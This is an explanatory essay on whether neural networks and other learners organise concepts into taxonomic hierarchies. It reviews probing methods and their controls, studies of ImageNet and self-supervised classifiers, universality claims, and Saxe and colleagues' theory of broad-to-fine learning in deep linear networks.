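# Whether all learning systems organise concepts into hierarchies, and how that could be tested

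## What the claim says, and its different versions

An artificial neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights gradually until the program does well on a set of examples. An image classifier takes in a photograph and returns a class name. Its trainers usually label each training photograph with one name, such as "husky", "Persian cat" or "fire engine". These are leaf labels, the most specific names in a taxonomy. The trainers don't supply the information that a husky is a dog or that a dog is an animal. Yet in *HINT*, Wang, Lee and Qi (2022) examined classifiers trained this way and found units tied to "mammal" and "animal" as well as to narrower classes.

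Some researchers take findings like this as a sign that learning systems in general, including brains, arrange their concepts in hierarchies. That claim is much broader than the findings, and it is hard to assess as it stands because people use "hierarchy" for several arrangements and "without labels" for several kinds of training.

### Three things called hierarchy

A taxonomic hierarchy arranges concepts by class inclusion. Every husky is a dog and every dog is an animal, so whatever is true of all animals is true of huskies.

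In a part-whole hierarchy, simpler things make up more complex ones. Lynch and Mallmann-Trenn (2019), in *Learning Hierarchically-Structured Concepts*, use the example of a human, who has a head, a body, two arms and two legs, each with parts of its own. An eye is not a kind of head, so it does not inherit a head's properties as a subcategory would in a taxonomy. In their mathematical model, every concept above the bottom level has the same number of parts, *k*, and a network recognises the concept when it has recognised a large enough fraction of them. A Picasso figure without a mouth or legs should therefore still count as human. The model does not represent category relations, such as a human being a kind of mammal.

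"Hierarchy" can also mean that concepts become more abstract from layer to layer. A network computes in layers, each working on the output of the one before. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe image classifiers whose early layers detect edges and curves and whose later layers detect floppy ears and wheels.

A system can have any one of these without the other two. A plain table that assigns each word a list of numbers might place "husky" and "malamute" close together inside a larger "dog" region. The table has a taxonomy, but it has no layers and no record of a dog's parts. A bicycle maker's parts database records that a wheel has spokes and a bicycle has wheels, but it has no kinds and no stages of processing. A network that estimates the distance to a surface could have early layers that respond to edges and late layers that respond to distance, whatever the surface's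 colour or texture. Its layers would grow more abstract without sorting anything into kinds or assembling anything from parts.

In practice the three senses overlap. Lynch and Mallmann-Trenn prove that a network needs at least two layers to recognise a two-level part-whole hierarchy reliably when the input is noisy, so parts and layers are connected. A taxonomy doesn't need several layers, because a single layer can output "husky", "dog" and "animal" side by side, given suitable inputs. The dog detectors that Olah and colleagues traced combine eyes, snout, fur and tongue over several layers to separate dogs from other things. That result mostly concerns parts, though it is easy to cite as evidence of a taxonomy. The taxonomic sense is the main subject here, and evidence about parts or layers bears on it only indirectly.

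### Neurons, directions and probes

A neuron is one unit of a network, and its activation is a single number for each input. One neuron per concept would make life simple, but Olah and colleagues describe a neuron in InceptionV1, a well-known image classifier, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. So researchers also look for directions, which are weighted combinations of many neurons. If *h* is the list of activations in a layer and *w* a list of weights of the same length, the strength of a concept along the direction *w* is

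w·h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + w₃h₃ + …

A single neuron is the special case in which every weight but one is zero.

Researchers test whether a concept can be read from a layer by training a probe, a simple classifier that receives only that layer's activations. For "dog", they run many photographs through the network, record the activations *h* for each, label each photograph as dog or not dog, and fit *w* and an offset *b* so that w·h + b is high for dogs. Then they test the probe on photographs that were not used to train it.

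An accurate probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the network uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, describes a way to test for use by removing the probe's direction from the activations, computing h − (w·h / ‖w‖²)w, and checking whether the network's behaviour changes. If it does, the information mattered. If it doesn't, the question stays open, because the network may carry the same information elsewhere.

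A worse problem is that a highly nonlinear probe may, as Barez and colleagues warn, construct the property it is meant to detect out of noise. Studies therefore need a control, the same measurement made where the effect should be absent. One control, which the survey credits to Hewitt and Liang, trains the same probe on the same inputs with random labels. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. A probe that scores 95% on the real labels and 90% on random ones has a selectivity of five points, which makes the 95% much less impressive. Another control runs the probe on an untrained network.

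Higher-level concepts need a stricter control. "Dog" is a union of breeds, and a classifier that can tell a hundred breeds apart already produces a score for each of them. Adding up those scores gives a good dog detector, but the same method works equally well for an arbitrary group such as husky, teapot and fire engine, which nobody would say the network had learned as a concept. A working "dog" probe near the output of a leaf-label classifier is therefore weak evidence unless it is compared with probes for arbitrary groups of the same number of classes. A better test is to train the probe on some breeds and try it on breeds it has never seen. A probe that has found a real "dog" direction should recognise the new breeds, while a probe trained on part of an arbitrary group has no basis for identifying the rest.

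### Reference taxonomies and tree diagrams

All of this requires someone to decide which groups are correct. Most studies take them from WordNet, a hand-built database of English words linked by relations such as "is a kind of". For example, Wang and colleagues started with the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, the photograph collection their classifiers were trained on, and used WordNet to find the broader classes they belong to.

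Using WordNet as the reference is convenient, but it is one taxonomy among many. In the hierarchy that Wang and colleagues used, "person" stands beside "animal", with both under "whole". A zoologist would put people under animals, so a network that grouped people with apes would score worse against this hierarchy even though a zoologist would agree with the grouping. A network might also have groupings that no dictionary lists. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across contexts, and they state explicitly that it need not match any category people have a word for. Wang and colleagues concede that their method cannot handle concepts outside the hierarchy they supply.

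The alternative is to derive the groups from the network's own activations by hierarchical clustering. The common form of the algorithm measures the distance between every pair of items, joins the two closest into a cluster, and records the distance at which they joined. It then joins the next closest pair of items or clusters, and repeats this until one cluster remains. A branching diagram of these joins is called a dendrogram.

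The clustering algorithm always returns a tree, even when the data contain no groups. For example, suppose four cups of tea are at 50, 51, 52.1 and 53.3 degrees, and the distance between clusters is the gap between their nearest members. The first two cups join at a distance of 1, the 52.1-degree cup joins them at 1.1, and the last joins at 1.2. The result is a tree with three levels, although the temperatures are just four points on a line with no groups among them. Random numbers also produce a tree, because the algorithm merges any *n* items in *n* − 1 joins.

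A tree diagram therefore proves nothing about the network that supplied the distances. Any information lies in how well the tree fits those distances. In the tea example, the three joins happen at almost the same distance, which is a hint that the levels are spurious. Measures of tree-likeness quantify the fit, but they need a control as much as a probe's accuracy does. A reported hierarchy could come from the learner, the data or the tool, and a dendrogram alone cannot show which.

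### What "without hierarchical labels" can mean

The classifiers described so far learn only from leaf labels, without the labels "dog" or "animal", but the set of leaf labels still carries some information about the hierarchy. ImageNet's categories come from WordNet, which is itself a hierarchy, and they include so many dog breeds that, as Olah and colleagues remark, a classifier needs a large number of dog-related neurons for the task.

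Other networks learn from images without labels, typically by learning to recognise that two crops come from the same photograph. If such a network forms the concept "dog", it has to come from how dogs look and where people photograph them. This makes these networks the cleanest of the vision cases, though people still chose the photographs, and deleting the captions doesn't change how many of them show dogs.

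Language models learn from unlabelled text, usually by predicting the next word. This condition is considerably weaker than learning from unlabelled images, because writers have already put large parts of a taxonomy into the text. Ordinary text includes dictionaries, field guides and school textbooks, as well as sentences such as "a robin is a bird" and phrases like "dogs and other animals". A language model that places "robin" under "bird" may have inferred the grouping from how the two words are used, or learned it from explicit statements.

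### How general is the claim?

Someone who believes that learning systems organise concepts hierarchically might mean any of the following.

- Many systems do it, at least among those that people have examined.
- Any system that learns hierarchically structured data well will represent it hierarchically. This is conditional universality.
- Learning systems organise concepts hierarchically whatever the structure of their data. This is unconditional universality.
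- All systems arrive at the same hierarchy.

The weakest version of the claim is that many learning systems organise concepts into hierarchies. Enough positive studies with decent controls would establish it, and one counterexample would not refute it. The strongest version, unconditional universality, predicts that a system will learn a tree even when the data have some other shape, such as the colours around a colour wheel. A single well-trained network that represented those colours as a circle would refute it.

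*Abstractions are not Natural*, an online essay, describes two otherwise identical systems exploring the same world, one through a colour camera and the other through a black-and-white one. If only the colour system forms a concept of blue, that is probably no evidence against the view that learners converge on the same concepts, because the difference obviously comes from what each system could observe. Similarly, a learner that never meets hierarchical data and never forms a tree counts against the unconditional claim that all learners form hierarchies, but is irrelevant to the conditional claim, which covers only learners exposed to hierarchical data.

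Conditional universality is the version most worth testing, but it has two weak points. "Learns well" has to mean performing well on new examples, or else a program that memorised every training photograph would count as a counterexample. Researchers also have to show that the data are hierarchical without looking inside the learner. If the only evidence that the data are hierarchical is that networks form trees from them, the claim is true by definition and can't be tested.

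Lynch and Mallmann-Trenn's guiding thesis, that brain representations mirror the structure naturally present in real-world concepts, is close to this version. They prove something narrower. Their hierarchy is the part-whole kind, they designed the network for the purpose (using an existing learning rule, Oja's, to adjust its weights), and the network must learn the parts of a concept before it sees the whole. Their theorem shows that a learner can mirror the structure of its data, but not that every learner would.

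The claim that all systems share one hierarchy is independent of the others, since two systems could each organise concepts into a tree but put whales on different branches. A related dispute surrounds the natural abstraction hypothesis, John Wentworth's proposal that a wide variety of cognitive systems will converge on the same low-dimensional summaries of the world. The essay *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* splits it into three sub-claims: that the world permits such summaries, that people's everyday concepts are among them, and that different kinds of mind converge on them. It also discusses John Maxwell's distinction between a unique set of abstractions that every system reaches and a small stock of useful ones from which different systems draw. Differences between human cultures count against the unique set more than against the useful stock. One of the essay's examples comes from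 Richard Nisbett's *The Geography of Thought*, which held that a sharp Western division between "human" and "animal" made evolution harder to accept in the West than in the East. If he was right, people have disagreed about one of the larger branches of the tree.

### Where the idea of universality comes from

The claim of universality raises a more general question about whether separately trained networks learn the same features, hierarchical or not. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image classifiers with the same architecture on the same ImageNet photographs, changing only the random starting weights. All four finished with almost equal accuracy, between 58.65% and 58.84%. To test whether the networks had reached this accuracy in the same way, the researchers took each neuron in one network and looked for the neuron in the same layer of another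 whose activations correlated with it most closely across the validation images.

In the first layer, the best-matched pairs had correlations near 1, and the worst had correlations near 0.3. The networks shared a core of features, but each also had features with no counterpart in the other. Some of the mismatch may arise because networks use different numbers of neurons for the same features. If one network uses six neurons for faces and another uses five, one neuron has no partner even though both networks represent faces. Li and colleagues found evidence that groups of neurons overlap in what they represent even when the individual neurons differ. But the four networks had the same design and were trained on the same dataset, so they are limited evidence for a claim about learning systems in general.

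Olah and colleagues added evidence for the hypothesis and gave it its current name. Their essay makes three claims, all of which they call speculative. The third is that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks", where a circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them. They found curve detectors in four different architectures, along with detectors for boundaries between coarse and fine texture. They also saw some low-level features recur in networks trained on a different set of photographs. They acknowledged that this evidence was anecdotal and limited to a few low-level features.

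They also raised a problem for correlation studies such as Li's. A neuron that detects fur and one that detects dogs' bodies will fire on many of the same pictures, so they correlate strongly despite detecting different things. The same problem applies to taxonomies, because a unit that seems to represent "mammal" may really represent fur.

The hypothesis has since split into two versions. Weak universality, in Barez and colleagues' terms, holds that networks converge on the same algorithms or recurring patterns of computation, perhaps with different internal representations. Strong universality holds that the representations themselves converge on a common form, an idea now often discussed as the Platonic representation hypothesis. In their survey, Barez and colleagues find reasonable support for the weak version in features, attention patterns and circuits that recur across models. Support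 for the strong version is thinner and rests mostly on measures of similarity between representations, which recent studies have found to be fragile. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) include common representations across models among the regularities that such a theory would have to explain.

Neither form is quite a claim about hierarchy. Two networks could have the same tree of concepts but represent it with entirely different neurons, or have identical curve detectors but sort animals differently. Evidence that features converge therefore doesn't show that taxonomies do. Testing that requires measuring the taxonomy in each network and comparing the results.

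## Image classifiers trained only on specific labels

Wang and colleagues built HINT to find the neurons responsible for each concept in a taxonomy. They applied it to four image classifiers, VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3, which were trained only on ImageNet's 1,000 most specific labels. All four are convolutional networks, in which each neuron checks every position of the image for the same pattern. A layer with 512 neurons therefore produces a grid with 512 activations at each position.

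### How HINT scores a neuron

HINT starts with a saliency map, which shows how much each position in a layer matters to the network's answer. Wang and colleagues compute it by measuring how much the score for a class would change if the activations at each position changed slightly. If the concept is "mammal" and the photograph shows a husky, they use the score for the leaf label "husky", because the network has no output for "mammal". They rescale the map to run from 0 to 1, count the positions at 0.5 or above as regions responsible for "mammal", and treat the rest as background.

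Next they collect such regions from many photographs and train a linear probe on them. The probe receives the activations *r* at one position and returns

L(r) = σ(α·r)

where α holds the probe's weights and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The result should be high for mammal regions and low for background and for regions responsible for other concepts.

The weights are a poor guide to which neurons matter, because neurons overlap in the information they carry. Wang and colleagues instead use Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. A member's Shapley value is the average amount that member adds on joining, across all the orders in which the team could assemble. Suppose a probe is right 50% of the time with neither or only one of two neurons, and 90% of the time with both. Whichever neuron joins first adds nothing and the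 other adds 40 points, so each has a Shapley value of 20 points, whereas testing each neuron alone would have given both a score of zero.

A layer has far too many combinations of neurons to try them all, so the researchers sample. They keep a random subset *S* of neurons intact, scramble the others, retrain the probe, and compare its output with and without neuron *d* among the intact ones. With *M* subsets and *R* regions, the neuron's score is

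φ = (1/R) Σᵣ | (1/M) Σᵢ ( L with Sᵢ and d − L with Sᵢ alone ) |

The vertical bars make the formula ignore the sign of the difference, so a neuron that lowers the "mammal" score counts as much as one that raises it. Wang and colleagues repeat the calculation for every neuron and concept, and list the ten highest-scoring neurons for each concept in the WordNet hierarchy.

### What HINT found

In VGG-19, the "mammal" probe's F1 score rose from 0.04 at a shallow layer to about 0.8 at a deep one. F1 combines the share of the probe's detections that are correct with the share of mammal regions it finds. On whole photographs, the deep-layer probe covered 76.4% of the target region in pictures of mammals, compared with 8.8% in pictures of people and 3.6% in pictures of plants.

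Neuron 445 in that deep layer contributed more than any other to "animal", "vertebrate", "mammal" and "carnivore", and it also contributed to "canine". Wang and colleagues conclude that it captures both general and species-specific features that the training labels did not include. But a neuron that responded only to dogs' faces could also score highly on all five probes, without any concept broader than "dog". A husky region is a positive example for all five concepts, and ImageNet contains many dogs.

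Some neurons scored highly for concepts with little in common. Neuron 199 contributed to both "bird" and "car", and the bird probe responded to car wheels as well as to the bodies of birds. Wang and colleagues say the neuron can detect both, but their activation maps show that it is active on birds' heads and inactive on car wheels. A score that ignores signs counts both responses equally. Neuron 445, which also contributed to "bird", is similarly ambiguous. It might respond to something that mammals and birds share, or only to mammals, so that its activity helps to rule birds out.

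The researchers did run a control to test their ranking of the neurons. They trained "animal" probes on the top-scoring neurons and on randomly chosen ones, then used them to locate birds in a separate set of photographs. With a tenth of the neurons in a ResNet-50 layer, the probe trained on top-scoring neurons located 60.2% of the birds correctly, and the probe trained on random neurons located 4.7%. In VGG-16 the figures were 66.6% and 56.2%, and they were almost equal when the probes used 40% of the neurons. The ranking is therefore informative, but in VGG-16 nearly any tenth of the layer is enough to find an animal. Because so many neurons carry this information, "animal neurons" is a loose description.

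### Readable is not the same as organised

HINT's result for "mammal" shows that a probe can read the category from the network, but not that the network arranges its classes by that category.

For example, suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons, one for each class, and each neuron has an activation of 1 for its own class and 0 for every other. Any two classes are then exactly √2 apart. A husky is as far from a malamute as from a teapot, so the layer has no taxonomy. A probe could still identify mammals without error by adding up the activations of the mammal neurons. An effect called neural collapse pushes the last layers of real classifiers towards something like this arrangement late in training.

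In an organised layer, the distances between classes match the tree. Breeds of dog are closer to each other than to cats, and dogs and cats are closer to each other than to trucks. Researchers can measure this without training a probe on labels for which classes are mammals.

With HINT, the experimenters supplied the grouping. Their hierarchy separates people from animals, which helps explain why the "mammal" probe scored low on people.

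Wang and colleagues did not compare "mammal" with arbitrary groups of the same number of classes, so its F1 score of about 0.8 can't show that mammals lie together in the layer. They also did not run HINT on an untrained network, which would show what training contributes. If a probe could find mammals in a network with random weights, the fur and outdoor backgrounds in the photographs would explain the result, regardless of what the network had learned. They did randomise some of the layers in one experiment, but that was to check a saliency method.

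The probe's failure at the shallow layer is somewhat reassuring, because it shows that a linear probe can't extract "mammal" from just any activations. However, a single position in a shallow layer covers only a small patch of the photograph, and even a person might not be able to recognise a mammal from a few pixels of fur.

Four years before HINT, *Learning Hierarchical Visual Representations in Deep Neural Networks Using Hierarchical Linguistic Labels* (Peterson, Soulos and colleagues, 2018) looked for organisation in Inception-v3, one of the four networks that Wang and colleagues later used. The researchers drew a dendrogram from the 2,048 activations of the network's last hidden layer. The network trained on leaf labels showed no clear hierarchy, and a two-dimensional map of its activations had dogs in several separate clusters. The researchers then trained the same architecture on 308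 everyday names, with "dog" in place of the breeds. This time the dogs formed one tight cluster, and the dendrogram had three main branches, for dogs, other natural things and artificial things, although no label marked anything as natural or artificial. This network's activations also explained 57% of the variance in people's judgements of similarity, compared with 38% for the leaf-label network.

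One team could read "animal" from Inception-v3, while another found no tree in it. The teams studied different layers, and both can be right. The evidence from Peterson and colleagues also has weaknesses. They judged the diagrams by eye, and they compared a ready-made network with one they had trained themselves, so the labels may not have been the only difference. They also note that in an earlier study, a different network trained on leaf labels predicted human judgements about as well as their everyday-name network did. Their result is a reason to doubt that leaf labels always produce a clear tree, but it doesn't show that they never do.

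### ImageNet's debt to WordNet

Both teams relied on an unusual set of classes. ImageNet has more than 20,000 categories. The 1,000 in the standard training set are a random selection of leaves from WordNet's tree, subject to some rules for avoiding ambiguity (Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues, 2017, *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*). Peterson and colleagues report that dogs make up over 10% of the photographs.

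WordNet therefore influenced which distinctions the networks had to learn, and HINT then used it again to choose which groups to look for. A network trained to classify one breed of dog and 120 kinds of chair would need many features for telling chairs apart but few for dogs. *Divide and Contrast* (2021) shows that the selection of classes has a large effect, at least on networks trained without labels. Networks trained only on images from ImageNet's 130 canine classes were much better at telling canines apart than networks trained on the full collection, despite having had a fifth as many training updates.

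But WordNet can't explain everything. Huskies and malamutes are both among the classes because of WordNet, but they look alike regardless of it. Alsallakh and colleagues also found that the networks' groupings sometimes differed from WordNet's. The networks often confused "fruit" with "edible fruit", which are on different branches in WordNet. They also confused "monitor" with "desktop computer", although a monitor is part of a desktop computer, not a kind of one. In these cases the photographs explain the networks' behaviour better than WordNet does.

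### Which classes the networks confuse

Researchers can study how a classifier organises classes without a probe by looking at its mistakes. Alsallakh and colleagues made a confusion matrix for each of several publicly available ImageNet classifiers. This table counts how often the network labels photographs of one class as another. They then reordered the rows and columns to put similar classes next to each other. More than 98% of the mistakes fell into two blocks, one for natural objects and one for artefacts. If each block held half the classes and the mistakes were random, only about half the mistakes would fall within the blocks. Smaller blocks appeared within the large ones, and ordering the classes by WordNet gave the same grouping.

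The 98% figure is far too high to be just the pattern that reordering any table would bring out. It is better evidence of organisation than HINT's scores, because nobody trained anything to detect "natural object". It is also compatible with the poor dendrogram from Inception-v3, because a dendrogram depends on the distances between all the classes, including those the network never confuses, while a confusion matrix records only which wrong answers the network comes closest to choosing.

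The two large blocks appeared early in training. AlexNet, an older classifier, separated natural objects from artefacts after one pass through the training photographs, and subgroups emerged during the second pass. By the end, it mostly confused classes within narrow groups, such as breeds of dog. Alsallakh and colleagues also trained linear probes on each layer and found that early layers could separate the broadest groups almost as well as the network's output could.

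This seems to conflict with HINT, where the probe could not detect "mammal" at a shallow layer. The results probably differ partly because HINT's probe uses data from one position at a time, whereas Alsallakh and colleagues classified whole photographs. "Mammal" is also a much narrower group than "natural object", which a network might recognise from little more than overall colour and texture. Whether networks learn general categories before specific ones therefore depends on how general the categories are.

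The groups also follow appearance closely. Alsallakh and colleagues found that neurons responding mainly to one group usually detected a shared shape, pose or background. Birds, mammals and insects differed in shape and pose, while background mattered for fish. Some neurons that responded to wheeled vehicles also responded strongly to mammals, because both often appear in similar poses. For "devices", a category that people define largely by function, no neuron responded very differently to members and non-members.

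Removing the colour from the photographs reduced precision by 60% for fruit and 67% for prepared dishes, but by only 3% for wheeled vehicles. The network then confused foods with tableware, cookware and fungi. A network that identifies fruit largely by colour has a category that overlaps with the human one on ordinary photographs but isn't quite the same.

Alsallakh and colleagues then built the hierarchy into AlexNet's training. They added extra outputs to its early layers, trained those outputs to identify broad groups, and removed them after training. The share of photographs for which the right class was missing from the network's five best guesses fell from 19.6% to 13.0%. This gain could mean that AlexNet had not already made full use of the hierarchy. *Hierarchy in Vision Models* (Stevens, 2024), a review of the literature, suggests another explanation. In older networks the training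 signal fades on its way back to the early layers, and extra outputs would restore it whether or not they carried useful information about groups. Newer designs such as ResNet already counter this fading, so they might gain nothing from the extra outputs.

Stevens concludes from his review that vision models naturally learn hierarchical structures, but he also describes a 2020 study by Bertinetto and others that fits this conclusion less well. The study measured how bad each mistake was by the distance between the right and wrong answers in ImageNet's tree, so calling a cat a dog is a milder mistake than calling it a jet plane. Between 2012 and 2017 classifiers made steadily fewer mistakes, but the average mistake did not become milder. One might have expected it to if learning well brings a better taxonomy. However, the average covers only the mistakes that remain, and many of those may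 involve mislabelled photographs or pictures of several objects.

### Networks trained without labels

None of this separates the influence of the photographs from that of the leaf labels. Self-supervised networks help because they need no labels. They learn to match altered copies of the same photograph, and regularisation during training stops them from giving every photograph the same activations.

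Researchers often use CIFAR-100 for this purpose. It contains 60,000 tiny photographs in 100 classes, grouped into 20 superclasses of five, so that "fish" contains aquarium fish, flatfish, rays, sharks and trout. In *Reverse Engineering Self-Supervised Learning*, Ben-Shaul, Galanti and colleagues (2023) trained networks on the photographs without using the labels, then tested them with linear probes. Accuracy on both classes and superclasses rose well above that of the untrained network, a comparison that provides one of the controls HINT lacks. The networks learned early on to match copies of the same photograph, but kept improving on classes and superclasses long afterwards. Superclasses gained more than classes in the deeper layers. Most of the later improvement coincided with progress on regularisation, and Ben-Shaul and colleagues say they don't know why that should sort photographs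 by meaning.

They also compared probes for real classes with probes for random labels. The random labels were the outputs of an untrained classifier, so they were consistent but meaningless. Probes for the real classes improved greatly during training, while probes for the random labels hardly improved. Training therefore favours real categories over arbitrary divisions of the photographs. But the random labels can split photographs of trout between groups, so the comparison doesn't test whether "fish" is easier to read than an arbitrary group of whole classes, such as trout, lamps, clocks, tulips and tractors. A network that had formed the 100 classes but no broader categories could produce the same result.

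*HEX* (Kokilepersaud, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites Ben-Shaul and colleagues for the emergence of hierarchy and measures it in a self-supervised ResNet-50 at intervals over 450 passes through CIFAR-100. Photographs from the same superclass had more similar activations than photographs from different ones, and this difference grew during training. The paper also reports the effective rank of sets of 500 photographs, which is roughly the number of independent directions over which their activations spread. It was lower for photographs from one superclass than for photographs drawn at random, and this gap also grew.

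These results measure organisation, but the comparison favours the superclasses. A set from one superclass contains five classes, while a random set contains nearly all 100, and any five classes would probably spread over fewer directions than 100 do. The similarity result has a related problem, because Kokilepersaud and colleagues don't say that they left out pairs from the same class. For a test photograph of a trout, about a fifth of the other photographs in its superclass are also of trout. A fairer control would compare each superclass with five arbitrary classes and count only pairs from different classes.

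HEX is mainly meant to improve training by pushing apart photographs that belong to the same broad group. Without labels, it estimates the groups by treating very similar activations as a sign that photographs belong together. This raised the accuracy of SimCLR, a self-supervised method, on CIFAR-100 from 64.5% to 67.6%. Using the true superclasses instead raised it to 69.2%, so the network's own similarities are only a rough guide to the superclasses.

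The training method may also bias self-supervised networks towards broad groups. Stevens thinks this is likely for methods that contrast each photograph with others picked at random. Most of the random photographs show something completely different, so the network can succeed by learning broad distinctions and gains little from learning fine ones. If he is right, the upper levels of the tree come partly from the training method and partly from the photographs.

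Kataoka, Nagano and Oizumi (2025), in *Exploring internal representation of self-supervised networks*, tested whether the groups extend to categories absent from the network's training. They trained a ResNet-18 without labels on some of CIFAR-100's classes and held out the rest. For each held-out class, they averaged the activations of ten photographs to make a prototype, then assigned further photographs to whichever of two prototypes was closer. They tabulated the error rates for all pairs of held-out classes and applied hierarchical clustering to the table. The resulting clusters were close to the broad categories that people use.

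This answers some of the objections to the earlier studies. The network had no outputs for the new classes and no training on their photographs, so the groups can't be an artefact of how it had learned those classes. It is still unclear which features bring the classes together. The classifiers that Alsallakh and colleagues examined recognised fish partly by their backgrounds, and a network without labels might likewise group unfamiliar fish by the water around them.

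## What theory predicts for networks trained on class labels

Classifiers trained on leaf labels mostly confuse a class with its near neighbours, and networks trained without labels group unfamiliar animals much as people do. Neither finding explains why a network would do this when nothing in its training requires it. Two theoretical results on this question appear to conflict. One is that a network learns the broad branches of a taxonomy before the fine ones. The other is that a classifier trained for long enough spaces its classes equally far apart, which leaves no taxonomy in its last layer.

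### Learning one pattern at a time

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) derived the first result for deep linear networks, in which each neuron outputs only a weighted sum of its inputs. With two layers of weights, W₁ and W₂, the network turns an input *x* into the output W₂W₁x. A single layer could compute the same output, but the second layer changes how the network learns, and the equations for that learning are simple enough to solve exactly.

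The input names an item, such as a canary, and the network has to output the item's properties, such as "can fly". Together the examples form a table of items against properties. A standard technique called singular value decomposition splits the table into a sum of patterns. Each pattern links items to properties that tend to occur together, and its singular value, *s*, measures how much of the table it accounts for. If the weights start out very small, training changes them slowly and the inputs are uncorrelated, the network learns each pattern independently of the others, along the curve

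a(t) = s·e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

Here a(t) is the strength of the pattern in the network after *t* passes through the examples, a₀ is its tiny initial strength, and τ is a time constant that is longer when training changes the weights in smaller steps. The strength stays near zero for a while, rises quickly and levels off at the pattern's singular value, *s*. This takes about (τ/s)·ln(s/a₀) passes, so a pattern with twice the singular value takes roughly half as long.

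The speeds differ because the network has two layers. A pattern's strength is the product of a weight in each layer, and each weight grows at a rate proportional to the other. While the strength is small, it therefore grows exponentially at a rate proportional to *s*, so a pattern with a modestly larger *s* is learned much earlier. In a single-layer network, every pattern's strength covers the same fraction of the remaining distance to its final value at each step, so all the patterns are learned at about the same time.

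### Canary, salmon, oak and rose

Saxe and colleagues illustrate this with a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. In a slightly fuller version of their example, all four items grow, the animals move, the plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own: the canary flies, the salmon swims, the oak has bark and the rose has petals. The number of properties that each pair has in common is then:

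| | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Salmon | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Oak | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Rose | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

A set of weights, one per item, is a pattern in the table if multiplying the table by the weights only scales them. The scaling factor is the pattern's eigenvalue. With +1 for animals and −1 for plants, the canary's row gives 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3. The salmon's row also gives 3, and the two plant rows give −3, so animal against plant is a pattern with an eigenvalue of 3. Equal weights for all four items give 7, the eigenvalue for what the items have in common. Canary against salmon gives 3 − 2 = 1, and so does oak against rose. The singular values are the square roots of these eigenvalues, about 2.65, 1.73, 1 and 1.

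If every pattern starts at a strength of 0.001, the deep network finishes learning what the four items share at about 3.0τ, the difference between animals and plants at 4.3τ, and the two finer differences at 6.9τ. A single-layer network finishes learning all of these between 6.9τ and 7.9τ, with no broad-to-fine order. Between 4.3τ and the last stage, the deep network separates animals from plants but represents the canary and the salmon almost identically in its hidden layer.

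This produces some odd mistakes during training. The network's estimate that a salmon can fly rises to 0.25 with the first pattern and 0.5 with the second, because the salmon is an animal and half the animals fly. The estimate falls to zero only when the network learns to tell a salmon from a canary. Saxe and colleagues compare such errors to children's belief that worms have bones. They also show that the network learns distinctions in the same order as an older simulated nonlinear network, which separated animals from plants first, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and individual species last.

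Saxe and colleagues found that, as in the example, broader distinctions have larger singular values in data where properties pass down an evolutionary tree and occasionally mutate along a branch. But if the categories at some middle level, such as "bird" and "fish", have strongly opposed properties, that level can have the largest singular value, and the network then learns it first. Learning broad distinctions before fine ones therefore depends on the usual pattern of similarities in a taxonomy.

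### What happens when there are only labels

A leaf-label classifier learns to output "canary" for a canary, a label no other item shares, rather than properties such as "moves" or "has roots". If these labels are the four items' only properties, the table of shared properties has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, and all four eigenvalues equal 1. The network therefore learns to tell animals from plants at the same speed as it learns to tell the canary from the salmon, and it ends with all four items equally far apart in the hidden layer.

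By contrast, a network trained on the full set of properties still represents the hierarchy when training ends. The same equations predict that the canary's final hidden-layer representation is about 1.41 from the salmon's and 1.65 from either plant's.

With leaf labels only, the hierarchy therefore has to come from similarity among the inputs. The learning curve above leaves that out because it assumes uncorrelated inputs. However, the equations behind it also cover correlated inputs, and at the start of training, while the weights are tiny, they depend only on how inputs and outputs vary together. Suppose the network receives the seven properties as its input and has to output the label. This swaps the rows and columns of the original table but leaves the singular values unchanged, so the network again initially learns to separate animals from plants faster than canaries from salmon.

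Photographs are more like this second case, since similar animals produce similar inputs whatever their labels. The choice of classes also matters, because a pattern's singular value reflects how much of the training set it accounts for. ImageNet contains many dogs, so the difference between dogs and everything else is a large pattern.

### Trees, rings and other shapes

The theory also covers data that don't form a tree. Saxe and colleagues applied the same equations to items arranged in clusters, rings, grids and orderings. When items form a ring, so that each resembles its neighbours on either side, the patterns are waves running around the ring, and the network's representation takes the shape of the ring. The learner is the same in each case and only the data differ. If the theory is right even about these simple networks, it is false that all learning systems organise concepts into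 hierarchies whatever data they learn from.

Conditional universality does much better. For deep linear networks that start from small weights, Saxe and colleagues describe progressive differentiation as an inevitable consequence of hierarchical data. The theory also avoids the circularity that threatens the conditional claim, since anyone can calculate the singular values from the table of items and properties without looking inside a network. It even predicts which categories a network will miss. Suppose a category consists of K₁ items and K₂ properties, out of N₁ items and N₂ properties in all. Each of those items has each of those properties with probability *p*, and every other combination occurs with a lower probability *q*. Saxe and colleagues define the category's coherence as

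C = [(p − q)² / q(1 − q)] · K₁K₂ / √(N₁N₂)

and show that the network doesn't learn the category at all unless C exceeds 1. In a world of 1,000 items and 1,600 properties, with the bracket equal to 1, a category of 40 items and 40 properties has a coherence of about 1.26 and is learnable. One with 30 of each has a coherence of 0.71, so the network misses it.

The theory is hard to apply to photographs because they do not come with a table of properties. One could compute singular values from the raw pixels, but two photographs of the same dog can have very different pixels, and a deep network builds its own features as it trains. There is still no agreed way to predict how hierarchical a set of real images will be for a given network.

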